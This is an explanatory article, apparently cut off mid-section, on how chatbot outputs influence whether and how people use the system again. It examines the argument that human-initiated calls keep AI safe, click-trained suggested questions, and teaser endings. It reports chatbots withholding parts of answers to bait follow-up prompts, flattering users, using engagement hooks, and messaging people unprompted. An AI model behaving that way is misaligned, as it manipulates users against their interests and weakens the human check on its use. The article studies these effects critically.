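# How AI outputs affect whether and how people use the system again

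## Why might it matter that a person starts every call?

Most chatbots and AI assistants do nothing until a person types a request, an arrangement called human initiation. The request and the response it produces make up one call. After responding, the system does nothing until the person makes another call.

People sometimes argue that a system is safer if a person has to start every call, because users can stop it by no longer calling it. An automated trading program, by contrast, keeps running until someone interrupts it, which requires a working switch and a person who notices the problem in time.

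The person who receives each response also decides whether to make the next call. This creates a difficulty because a response can pressure them toward one choice as well as inform them.

### The argument and its missing premise

Spelled out, the safety argument runs as follows.

1. The system acts only while it responds to a call.
2. Every call needs a decision by a person.
3. A person who can decide to call can also decide not to.
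4. So people can stop the system by not calling it.

On this view, every decision about whether to call the system is a check, because someone can refuse or stop and so prevent what would otherwise happen. This kind of check is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals or the model to cooperate, and because the system does nothing if everyone forgets about it.

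Having a person start every call provides only a limited check. One call can set off hours of automated work, so the checks can come hours apart. Not making another call does not undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. Each user controls only their own calls, so a million people would have to stop separately unless the company or a government stopped the service for all of them.

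The less obvious limit is that the four steps depend on an unstated assumption, that the system doesn't influence the person's decision in a way that makes it a poor check. Similarly, requiring a customer's signature on every bank transfer is a poor check against theft if the customer signs whatever the thief hands them.

The qualifier "in the wrong way" is needed because an output can influence the decision to call again without anything going wrong. For example, someone may return to a chatbot because yesterday's answer fixed their printer. Good answers should bring people back. The worry is about outputs that make another call more likely whether or not it helps the person, and it takes care to say when that influence is strong enough to defeat the check.

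### Tools, oracles and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for "tool AI", the idea that a system is safer if it only answers people. He made it in a post criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI, for assuming that an advanced AI would be an agent. In his description, both an agent and a tool calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only summarises the calculation for the user. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. He argued that the software has no reason to trick the driver because it has no overall quantity to maximise.

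Karnofsky's argument is related to the argument from human initiation but differs from it. In his account, safety comes from a person looking at the result and being free to discard it. Who starts the calculation hardly matters to his case, so a program that emailed an unrequested route every morning would still seem to count as a tool.

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines the closely related "oracle AI" as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and finds considerable problems in controlling even such a narrow system. Karnofsky thought tools and oracles were importantly different. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a hostile agent in confinement or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful, while a tool had no wants.

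*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. A service typically delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources, and developers build new services as people want them. A society could therefore have very capable AI without any single program that pursues its own goals. However, a person does not necessarily start every call, because the client of a service may be another program. A system that only gives answers also still affects the world through what its clients do with them, which makes the distinction between an oracle and an agent less clear.

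Almost at once, a reader commenting on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, suggested that an oracle built for accuracy could influence which questions people asked it later, so as to be right more often. Another replied that the oracle's objective would cover only the current question, so it would have no motive to influence future ones. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* includes the same worry in its list of problems with oracles, since their responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions.

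The reply in the comments is reasonable if the oracle has an objective of that kind, and researchers have since tried to design systems along those lines. But the reply only addresses motives, and an output can change the next call even if the system has no motives.

### From one call to the next

A response changes what a person knows, what worries them, or how they feel about the product. The person then decides whether to call the system again and what to type. The next response starts from what they typed, and the cycle repeats.

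*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar circle in social media use. It draws on the theory of "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose content that fits their interests, the content shifts those interests, and the shifted interests guide the next choice. The spiral need not escalate, since other experiences can weaken it. But because choices can be shaped this way, repeatedly choosing the same thing is weak evidence of a fixed preference that the person already had. Li and colleagues extend this point to chatbots, arguing that a user's next prompt may partly reflect earlier replies, so evaluators should not treat each request as independent of what came before.

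Li and colleagues also hypothesize that the feedback loop is tighter in conversation than in a feed, though they do not claim to have measured this. A feed mostly selects among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new reply to the exact objection the user has just typed. If the product has a memory, a detail from Monday can also shape an answer on Friday. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes long-term use in a similar way. The user and the chatbot both adapt, so both are different at the five-hundredth exchange than at the tenth. The chatbot's replies open up some possibilities, the user picks among them, and the range of possibilities narrows over time.

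Small influences on the decision to call deserve attention because they can have a large effect on total use. Suppose that after every response a person has the same chance, p, of making another call. The average number of calls is then 1/(1 − p), which is five when p is 80% and ten when p is 90%. A change in style that raises p from 80% to 90% therefore doubles use of the system, although in nine decisions out of ten the person would have done the same thing under either style. Real people are less regular than this, but the example shows how use can grow a great deal even when people decide freely each time and can easily refuse.

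A slower feedback loop also runs through training data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that language models increasingly shape what people do and write, and that later models learn from records of those people. Developers can keep old data and filter out machine-written text, but neither step restores the independence of the human behaviour behind the new data. The argument from human initiation also relies on that independence.

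### Four things an output can change

If someone who has had a headache for three days asks a chatbot whether to worry, the response can affect what happens next in four ways.

An AI system's answer can change whether a person calls it again. Suppose someone asks about a headache. An answer that explains that most headaches pass and lists the few signs that need a doctor, such as a sudden and very severe onset or a stiff neck with fever, may leave her satisfied. If the answer instead includes brain tumours in a list of causes without indicating how rare they are, she may be back within a minute, even though every sentence in it may be true. A kind and patient answer can also lead her to open the app next month, when she might otherwise have rung a pharmacist.

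An AI system's answers can affect when a person stops using it. Someone trying to find what triggers a problem may plan to spend two minutes but spend forty, because each answer ends with an easily accepted proposal to look at one more possible trigger. The effect is clearest when the person is about to leave. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people and language models interact, cites research in which emotional appeals at the point of farewell prolonged the use of companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or characters for ongoing conversation. It also cites user research in which people mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary assistance, which is a problem for any check that relies on users to notice manipulation.

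An AI's output can change what a person asks next. Suppose a woman asks about a headache and the answer mentions screens, so she asks about blue light and then about glasses. She chose to type all three questions, but the subjects of the second and third came from the output. If she had closed the app after the first answer, she might never have thought of either.

Finally, the reply can change what text or permissions she supplies. It contains questions about her sleep, medicines and stress at work, and she answers them. Li and colleagues note that such questions make disclosure part of the feedback process, since they draw out information that the user had not planned to give and that then shapes later replies. The next reply might include a ready-made paragraph for her to paste in each morning as a headache diary, or it might propose access to the sleep data on her watch and a daily check-in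 at eight o'clock.

If she accepts the check-in, she gives up part of human initiation, because from tomorrow the exchange will begin without her. People give this kind of permission for good reasons. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described doing it routinely. He writes something that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural. He added that learning to do it safely had taken long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

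None of the four effects is bad in itself. A doctor would also ask about sleep and medicines, and would want to hear from her again if the pain got worse. Li and colleagues say that repeated use can strengthen learning and provide useful support, and they mention studies in which companion chatbots temporarily reduced loneliness. It helps to distinguish the four effects because they can occur separately. For example, a chatbot could determine most of what she asks about without changing how often she visits.

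### How influence can arise without intention

Chat models get their conversational habits largely from human feedback. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large amount of writing. They then show people pairs of responses to the same request and ask which is better. People cannot compare every response a model might produce, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each response. Usually, the gap between two scores determines the predicted preference. Equal scores mean an even split, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. The developers then generate many responses with the chat model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of response more common.

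Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object that training on human ratings rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences. They argue that this, together with imitating human writing, creates pressure toward outputs that steer people instead of simply informing them. They propose a predictor whose training ignores the effects of its answers. Their objection does not quite cover whether a user makes another call, though, because a rater who compares two answers about headaches is judging which one looks better, not deciding whether to come back tomorrow. Such training directly rewards approval, and any habits it produces that bring users back are a side effect.

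Companies can reach the same result more directly with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. One common measure is retention, the share of users still coming back after a given number of days. In a hypothetical test, half the users get answers about headaches that end with a proposal to go through possible triggers, and the other half get answers without one. After thirty days, 41% of the first group are still using the product, against 40% of the second. With enough users, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the company keeps the version with the proposals.

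No one here has tried to manipulate the woman with the headache. The model has not planned for her return and may not represent anything about next week. The product includes the proposals because people who saw them came back more often, and the staff who ran the test may never have read the sentences that had this effect. Li and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where ranking systems and engagement objectives (targets for how much people use a product) can shape behaviour without anyone intending harm.

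Drexler separates learning from performance. Rewards shape a model's behaviour during training, but the finished model works without receiving any. So even if Karnofsky is right that a tool has no reason to trick its user, the tool could still produce the kinds of sentence that keep its user asking, because training or testing favoured them. Drexler expected competition to add to this pressure. He warned that where developers measure success by the demand for their systems' outputs, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

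## How are suggested next questions chosen, and do people click them?

Many chatbots display a few suggested follow-up questions beneath each answer. If the user clicks one, the product sends it as their next message, as if they had typed it. The user still starts the next exchange, but only by approving a request that a model wrote.

Suggested next questions are the best-recorded way an answer can affect the next call. Products can log every suggestion they show and every click, whereas an offer in the answer's own text leaves no such clear record. Several companies have also published the methods they use to get more clicks.

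### From a conversation to a list of questions

Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, describe a system for the AI assistant of Baidu, the Chinese search company. A language model writes the suggestions from five inputs:

- the user's current question
- the assistant's answer
- the conversation before that
- a profile of the user, such as age, interests and tags based on past behaviour
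- questions that other people asked in the same session as a similar question

For the last input, the researchers count which questions appear together in Baidu's search logs. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old interested in fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism. The model suggests asking about insulin sensitivity, fasting methods for beginners and how to preserve muscle.

A language model with these inputs can already write sensible suggestions. The rest of the system is designed to raise the click-through rate (CTR), the share of displayed suggestions that users click.

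The obvious way to raise the click-through rate is to treat clicked suggestions as good training examples and ignored ones as bad, but clicks are noisy. In *From Clicks to Preference*, a study of ByteDance's chatbot Cici, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that users tend to click whichever suggestion comes first. They therefore kept only the training examples in which the user had skipped the first suggestion and clicked a later one.

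Baidu's system uses a second model to predict clicks. This click model compares a suggestion with each piece of context, takes account of its position in the list, and outputs the probability that the user will click it. The researchers trained it on 14 days of click records. The language model then writes several candidate lists for the same conversation, and each list's score is the sum of its predicted click rates:

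r(Y) = p̂(q₁) + p̂(q₂) + … + p̂(q_N)

Here Y is the list, q₁ to q_N are its suggestions, and p̂ is the predicted chance of a click. Suppose someone has asked about a headache, and the click model produces these invented figures for one list:

| Suggestion | Predicted chance of a click |
|---|---|
| When should I see a doctor about a headache? | 0.09 |
| Can screens cause headaches? | 0.06 |
| Does drinking water help? | 0.03 |

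The list scores 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.18, so a hundred displays should produce about 18 clicks. A rival list of three questions about brain tumours, which the click model rates at 0.12, 0.11 and 0.08, scores 0.31 and ranks higher. The formula does not depend on whether this person has any reason to think about brain tumours.

### Training on the winners

The system picks one preferred list and one rejected list from the candidates. It first discards lists that another model, trained on human ratings, judges to have too little variety. The highest-scoring list that remains becomes the preferred one. The rejected list scores more than two standard deviations below the average.

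The variety rule would probably remove the all-tumour list. A list that combined the top tumour question with the doctor and screen questions would still score higher than the original, at 0.27, and the rule would do less to prevent it.

Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the preferred list more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs with a wide gap in click scores count more, since a narrow gap could easily be an error by the click model. Training also uses a second set of pairs, in which the two lists have similar click scores but differ in variety, to move the model toward the more varied list.

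Each round of training changes the suggestions, which makes the click model less reliable because it learned from reactions to the old ones. Collecting fresh clicks is slow and expensive, so the researchers reuse the old records, giving more weight to lists that the updated language model would be more likely to write. They retrain the click model on the reweighted records, build new pairs and repeat. On one task, this raised the improvement in CTR from 63.05% to 70.50%, compared with 64.08% when the click model stayed fixed. The gains levelled off after about three rounds.

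### More clicks, less variety

Min and colleagues tested the system on two tasks. In the first, the assistant offers three follow-up questions after an answer. In the second, it offers about eight short refinements to a creative-writing request, such as "shorter" or "more elegant". The table shows changes in CTR relative to a model that was not trained on clicks, so a 70% gain would mean, for example, a rise from 10% to 17%.

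| Training | CTR, first task | Diversity, first task | CTR, second task | Diversity, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No click training | 0 | 85.63 | 0 | 81.42 |
| DPO on raw clicks | −1.42% | 83.94 | +1.54% | 76.78 |
| DPO on predicted clicks | +60.15% | 65.73 | +25.51% | 59.43 |
| Full Baidu system | +70.36% | 86.04 | +30.72% | 82.09 |

Training on raw clicks worked poorly. On the first task, three of the four methods that used them slightly lowered CTR, and simple imitation of clicked suggestions raised it by 4.61%. Training on predicted clicks worked far better, but the size of the gains is less certain because Min and colleagues mention online A/B tests without saying whether these figures come from them. If the figures came from the click model, they would favour the system, because the training selected for high scores from that model. ByteDance has firmer evidence from a seven-day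 live test on Cici, in which Yin and colleagues raised CTR by 34.03%.

Pursuing clicks alone lowered the score in the diversity column from 85.63 to 65.73. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked whether each suggestion differed from the user's question, led to something the answer had not covered, and differed from the other suggestions. A lower score means more buttons repeat the question, lead back to the answer or duplicate one another, so someone who clicks instead of typing has fewer real choices than there are buttons.

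Min and colleagues attribute the fall in diversity to similarity among the suggestions that attract many clicks. Their full system reverses the fall, and the added diversity slightly raises CTR. But when they cut the weight on diversity to a hundredth of its usual value, diversity dropped to 66.22 while CTR stayed fairly stable, so a company that tracked only clicks might not notice the drop.

A larger limitation of the repaired score is that it compares suggestions only within one list, not across users. If Baidu showed everyone with a headache the same three varied questions, each list could get a perfect score while the public's questions became more alike. This is plausible because the system uses other people's questions. If clicked suggestions enter the logs alongside typed questions, popular suggestions will influence later ones.

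*Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024), a study of an assistant in Adobe's business software, found that over 35% of typed questions were unrelated to earlier ones in the session. A model that bases its suggestions only on the conversation so far is unlikely to suggest these questions.

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment on developing ideas with a model, people's ideas became slightly less diverse when the model offered suggestions and more diverse when it asked them questions. By analogy, suggestion buttons may also have some narrowing effect, but the experiment studied a different activity.

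### Is a click the right target?

In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who work on a shopping assistant at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, argue that clicks are often a poor guide to which questions to suggest. They say a new product has few clicks to learn from, while Baidu's method, by their count, relied on more than 20 million interaction records. They also point out that people click on suggestions that turn out to be useless.

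The system scores each suggestion on answerability (whether the assistant can handle it), factuality, and information gain (whether it adds useful detail to the request, such as a brand or a budget). It multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. A question about whether the shop sells time machines might attract many clicks, but it fails on factuality. In live tests, the system increased chat interactions by 6.81% and orders by 8.47% compared with a simpler trained version.

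The approach still relies on clicks more than the paper's title suggests, since training begins with suggestions that users clicked. The evidence of success is that users chat and buy more. None of the three criteria covers whether the shopper already has what they came for. Under the published instructions, the model should write three options in the shopper's voice and, when a request is already clear and specific, broaden it with complementary or alternative topics.

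More chatting doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant has become more useful, though the extra orders are some evidence that it has. Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, lengthened shoppers' conversations by changing when an assistant asked clarifying questions, with no significant change in purchases.

By contrast, the Cici study suggests that clicks and usefulness can rise together. Across 100 test conversations, the final system gave an average of 0.8 more useful suggestions per list of three, according to ratings reviewed by human experts. But besides predicted clicks, Yin and colleagues also rewarded variety, brevity and other qualities, and penalized text that strayed too far from the kind the reward model had learned from. Without that penalty, the language model sometimes produced malformed text that scored highly,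 and the gain in usefulness halved.

So the case against clicks seems to me too strong if it means that they carry no information about what helps people.

 They carry some, and a company has to check separately for the qualities that they miss.

### Suggestions before the first message

*IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), by Hongwei Zheng and colleagues, describes a system that suggests conversation starters to people who have opened a chatbot but not yet typed anything. The system uses summaries of a person's past conversations to pick the interests most likely to draw them into a new one, then writes starters based on those interests. One example user had looked for anime wallpapers, read a cosplay tutorial and asked for a translation of a Latin article. The system left out the translation and suggested asking which character from the series *One Piece* would suit a beginner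 at cosplay.

This selection shifted the starters toward entertainment and other topics that easily draw people in, compared with the interests that the system extracted. The starters still covered a wider range of topics than the product's previous ones. But as the researchers retrained the model on newer data, its starters scored higher with the product's ranking model and covered fewer categories of interest, 5.28, down from 6.25. The researchers attribute the drop to the ranking model increasingly rewarding a narrow set of interests.

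In A/B tests on a very large chatbot product, the starters raised the click-through rate by 9.425% and the number of days people used the product by 0.184%. This suggests that most of the extra clicks came on days when people would have used the chatbot anyway. But if a product had 100 million users, each active four days a week, a 0.184% increase would add about 736,000 days of use a week. The tests measured active days only as an outcome, but a company could also train a model directly on return visits.

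### Who clicks, and what clicks replace

Reported rates of use for suggested questions vary widely. According to Techitcom's *Perplexity will begin placing ads via brand sponsored queries in AI chat*, Adweek reported that related questions, which the AI search engine Perplexity suggests to users, made up 40% of all its queries. That figure is old and second-hand.

A better-documented figure comes from *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of health professionals, mostly specialists, who searched a database of hospital records through a chatbot. They used 60 of the 183 suggestions they were shown, or 32.8%. Those 60 made up about 27% of the 221 questions they asked, excluding set questions and replies to the chatbot's requests for clarification.

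Advertisers can pay to influence what a person asks. Perplexity has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Powered Chatbots Capture 5.6% of Desktop Browser-Based Search Traffic*. Amazon sells sponsored prompts in its shopping assistant, Rufus. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon’s AI* reports that one seller got only 88 clicks from these prompts in a period when all its Amazon advertising brought 500,000. It is hard to judge how tempting the prompts were without knowing how many times Amazon showed them.

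*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that clicking replaces typing. Xie and Qi gave 28 people a social media feed dominated by two or three subjects and a chatbot that could change it. For half of them, the chatbot described the feed and offered clickable options, and for the other half it only displayed "How can I help you?" In the first group, 13 of 14 people used only the options in their opening round. The median person in that group typed nothing, compared with 73 characters in the second group.

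The options also led to conversations that might not have happened otherwise. Only seven of the 14 people in the second group opened the chat within five minutes, and four of the other seven later said they hadn't known what to say.

### The case for suggestions

Those four people are the best argument for suggestions, because a blank box is useful only to someone who can already put a request into words. A participant in an earlier round of interviews by Xie and Qi said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

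Suggestions may even widen what people explore. The group given options to click looked at posts from 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for the group that had to type, and felt no less in control. But the chatbot in the first group also spoke first and analysed the feed, so the difference can't be attributed to the buttons alone. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of being in control. Still, the result counts against any simple claim that clicking narrows people's interests, and good suggestions can help people explore beyond a feed that is already narrow.

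People who type all their own questions may also explore narrowly. In the diary study *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learning with ChatGPT asked questions within a narrower scope from the start than people using Google. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) found that some people write prompts in rigid, habitual ways, and proposed varied suggestions as a remedy.

Suggestions can also save work. In the hospital study, the chatbot asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions users wrote themselves, but only 1.7% of the suggested ones. Participants liked having suggestions, although many were simple next steps, such as changing the criteria for including patients, and took little account of the wider purpose of the search. In *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026), one learner praised a tool's follow-up questions for sparing them the effort of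 thinking up their own, and another said that using it made them want to keep chatting. But thinking up the next question may be part of learning a subject, so learners could lose something when a tool does it for them.

Whether suggestions replace that effort or help people begin it probably depends on what happens after the first few clicks. In the feed experiment, nine people came back for a third round with the chatbot, and four of them started typing.

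## Why do chatbots end answers with offers and teasers?

Many chatbot answers end with an offer to do more, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" The offer is part of the answer's text, unlike suggested questions shown on buttons, and the user can accept it by typing "yes".

Some answers end by mentioning something they leave out, so that the user will ask for it. ChatGPT users complained about these teasers in early March 2026, and nine days later OpenAI announced an update to reduce them.

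### When does the user need to reply?

A clarifying question asks for information that the answer depends on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the 3 March post launching a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, includes a sample conversation about very long-distance archery. The user wants help with the trajectory. The chatbot gives a simple worked example that ignores air resistance and asks for the arrow's speed, the distance and the wind. Calculating the right launch angle requires figures like these, so the user has a good reason to send another message.

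A closing offer comes after an answer that already gives the user everything they asked for. In another sample from the same post, a user asks about the biggest signing of the baseball offseason and why it matters. The chatbot names a player, explains its choice at length, and then adds, "If you want, I can also explain why this offseason felt quieter than expected".

An incomplete answer makes the user ask again for something they already requested. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Withholds Answers to Bait Users Into Follow-Up Prompts* includes an example from Reddit. Someone asked for cars that met certain requirements. ChatGPT listed some, then added that three others suited the user even better and that one of them was "truly underrated". The user has to ask to find out whether ChatGPT left better matches off its list or made up a reason to continue the conversation.

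It's often hard to tell from the wording alone which kind of ending it is. OpenAI's launch post also has a sample in which someone asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The chatbot gives nine numbered explanations and an "honest answer", then asks what usually goes wrong. That would be a sensible clarifying question if it came first, but the chatbot introduces it with "If you want a sharper take", which implies that the long answer was not its best.

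### From offers to teasers

Some users were already tired of closing offers in 2025. In *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that every response ended with a question about what the chatbot should do next, and compared this to talking to customer service. Another, in *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, compared the closing lines to "scaffolding left up after the structure is built".

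The offers in the March 2026 launch post were therefore not new. OpenAI printed answers from the old and new models side by side, and both baseball answers end with "If you want, I can also". The company was demonstrating other improvements, such as fewer needless refusals and a less overbearing tone, and did not comment on the endings.

Four days later, on 7 March, ChatGPT users on Reddit compared examples of endings that were more like clickbait. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut. The answer ended by warning of "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, especially for the user's type of hair. It didn't name the mistake, which may be the most useful fact in the conversation for someone about to visit a hairdresser.

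OpenAI announced its change on 16 March. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for that day describes a change to GPT-5.3 Instant that was meant to make its follow-ups sound better and cut down on "teaser-style phrasing". It gives three examples of the phrasing:

- "If you want…"
- "You'll never believe…"
- "I can tell you these three things that…"

The first of these, "If you want", had ended OpenAI's own sample answers thirteen days earlier. It is much milder than the other two, since it can introduce an ordinary offer. OpenAI did not say how common the teasers had been, how far the update reduced them or what had caused them.

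The entry is about phrasing, but a model can change its phrasing without changing the underlying behavior. A chatbot might stop writing "You'll never believe" and still leave the best three cars off the list. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised a similar problem about flattery a year earlier. He told Goldman (2025), a journalist at Fortune, that developers who train a model not to flatter people may instead teach it not to flatter them when "it'll be obvious".

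### Closing lines in late 2026

OpenAI has replaced its models several times since March, and complaints about closing lines have continued. GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT in July. In a forum post about it, *Serious Report*, a high school teacher wrote that answers kept ending with two or three suggested next steps, even though the teacher had repeatedly used the permanent instruction settings to tell ChatGPT not to do this. ChatGPT also ended its answer with a suggestion when the teacher asked how to stop them.

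This is one person's account, and it mixes lines in the answers with "Explore further" options that the teacher saw beneath summaries of the chatbot's memory. Those options may be part of the interface and not written by the model. Another forum member suspected that the teacher's personalization settings were the cause. Some users have instead noticed that ChatGPT's habitual offers have gone. The suggestions the teacher reports also differ from the March teasers, because suggesting a next step doesn't withhold anything.

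On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements. The change applied to free users and those on the cheapest plan, but not to the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. The announcement doesn't mention closing offers, though shorter answers may well have fewer of them. On the same day, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

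*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations. It checked the replies against nine rules, one of which forbids "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest overall violation rate, at 13.8%. The rate was 28.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about 60% for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. These totals also cover flattery, claims to have feelings and other behaviors, so a chatbot with a low total could still use many hooks. Averaged over all the models, the three most common violations were failing to disclose being an AI, posing as a replacement for human company, and flattery. Flattery was third at 54%, so the average rate for hooks was at most 54%.

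The rates also don't measure how often hooks appear in everyday use. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept messages that had led at least one older model to break a rule. They also looked for small talk and personal conversation, whereas the car list and the haircut were practical requests.

### What might cause the closing lines?

One explanation is that people rate answers with offers more highly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company uses ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and acknowledges that it gave short-term feedback too much weight in an update that made the model flatter people. This is good evidence about flattery, but applying it to closing lines is a guess. AI Productivity likewise says only that the teasers "likely" came from training on human ratings.

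The guess is plausible because even a slight preference among raters could produce a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in a closing offer, and choose the one with the offer 55% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score that answer about 0.2 points higher. Training then pushes the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers, and almost any answer can end with an offer, so the finished chatbot could make one far more than 55% of the time.

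Another possibility is that OpenAI asks for the offers in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. OpenAI has used the system prompt to adjust ChatGPT's manner. Its January 2026 release notes describe a system prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Goldman also quotes leaked instructions from 2025, in which OpenAI first told the model to match the user's "vibe" and later told it to be warm but honest. These lines concern tone and don't ask for closing offers, so this explanation still lacks a documented instruction to support it.

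Many users suspect that the offers exist to increase use. The user who wrote about scaffolding assumed that the purpose was partly "to encourage continued engagement", and AI Productivity suggests that OpenAI's internal measures may have rewarded longer sessions, but neither had inside information.

Closing lines could also have spread through product tests, as in the earlier headache example. In August 2024, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o because experiments and feedback had shown that users tended to prefer it. The company said it wanted to explain exactly how the new answers differed, but was still working out how to measure and describe such changes. OpenAI could therefore have released a model with a new habit without noticing, though there is no evidence that the March teasers began this way.

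The most innocent explanation is that closing lines help people whose requests are unclear or who don't know what the chatbot can do. The archery conversation supports this for clarifying questions. The evidence from suggested questions supports it for offers, since some people faced with an empty chat box didn't know what to type. But it is hard to see how this explanation could cover the wolf cut example, because a user who doesn't know what to ask would get more help from an answer that names the mistake.

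These causes can work together, and the evidence doesn't settle how much each contributed.

### Do a chatbot's questions draw people in?

Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, studied what users wrote after a chatbot asked them a question. They collected about 235,000 of these questions from four public conversation datasets and used a language model to sort them. About a quarter were "curious" questions, which invite the user to explore or reflect, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Most of the rest requested details, managed the task or kept the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

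The researchers paired each curious question with a different kind of question on the same broad topic, asked by a model from the same family. Among the possible matches, they chose the question whose earlier conversation was most similar, for example in the length of the user's last message. They then compared the users' next messages and adjusted for the remaining differences. The table shows how messages after curious questions differed from those after other questions.

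| Conversations | Next message contains a question | Length of next message | Next message expresses curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | +2.0 points | +11.3 words | +12.1 points |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.5 points | +5.9 words | +9.5 points |
| ShareGPT | −1.8 points | +3.3 words | +13.7 points |

People wrote more after a curious question, and a language model more often classified them as trying to understand something. They were not consistently more likely to ask a question back, and the small drop in ShareGPT could be due to chance. Results were weaker in the fourth dataset, OASST1, but human volunteers wrote the assistant's side of those conversations.

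The differences may come from the users rather than the questions. Chatbots tend to ask curious questions when a user is already arguing or reasoning about something. In WildChat, 69.5% of the questions that followed such messages were curious ones. These users would probably have written longer, more inquiring replies anyway, and matching on message length and topic only partly corrects for this. Borah and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations.

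Borah and colleagues also followed some conversations for five more user messages, using a different sample and a looser definition of curiosity. Users were less curious after curious questions for the first three messages, about equally curious at the fourth, and 1.4 points more curious at the fifth. The researchers find the late rise encouraging, but it is small, and the early figures are in the opposite direction to the main result.

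A more basic limitation is that the study can't show whether ending with an offer makes users more likely to write again. Every answer in the comparison contained a question, and every user replied, so someone who read "Would you like me to continue?" and closed the app is not in the data. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning users to get the same answers with or without the closing offer and counting how many in each group write again. The conversations are also old by 2026 standards, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

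A smaller part of the study bears on whether people like being asked questions. Fifty participants compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They most often preferred the direct answer, but more often picked the curious question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking or asking. The reply people like best can therefore differ from the one that makes them want to continue, and a company would get a different chatbot depending on which it trained for. However, the participants chose between an answer and a question, whereas a reply that ends with an offer includes both.

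### Chatbots that send the first message

A user sees a closing offer only after asking for something, but some chatbots, such as Meta's on Instagram, can message a person first.

A chatbot that messages people unprompted contradicts the first step of the argument from human initiation, which is that the system acts only while responding to a user. The person can still prevent a conversation by not answering, but they are now turning down an exchange that the product began. If the message reads like one from a friend, ignoring it may also feel ruder than not opening an app.

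ChatGPT can also message users who haven't just typed anything. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks, which let users set up reminders and recurring jobs. The user decides what the chatbot will do and when, whereas a chatbot on Instagram opens with a greeting because the company that runs it decided it should.

Replies to such greetings are also poor evidence of what people want. If a company only counts conversations, it can't distinguish someone who answers "not much, you?" to a chatbot's opening line from someone who opened the chatbot to ask a question.

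## Do persuasive or flattering answers bring people back?

An answer can make someone more likely to use the system again even if it doesn't end with an offer, a teaser or a question. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to walk out of a family dinner, and it tells her she was. She may trust it more and ask it about the next argument. She may also come to see her family as unfair, argue with them more, and ask the chatbot about those arguments too. Or she may stop asking her friends and rely on the chatbot alone.

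Researchers have some evidence on each of these effects, but most of it comes from asking people whether they would use a chatbot again or from measuring their opinions. Very little comes from counting how many people came back.

### Does flattery make people want to return?

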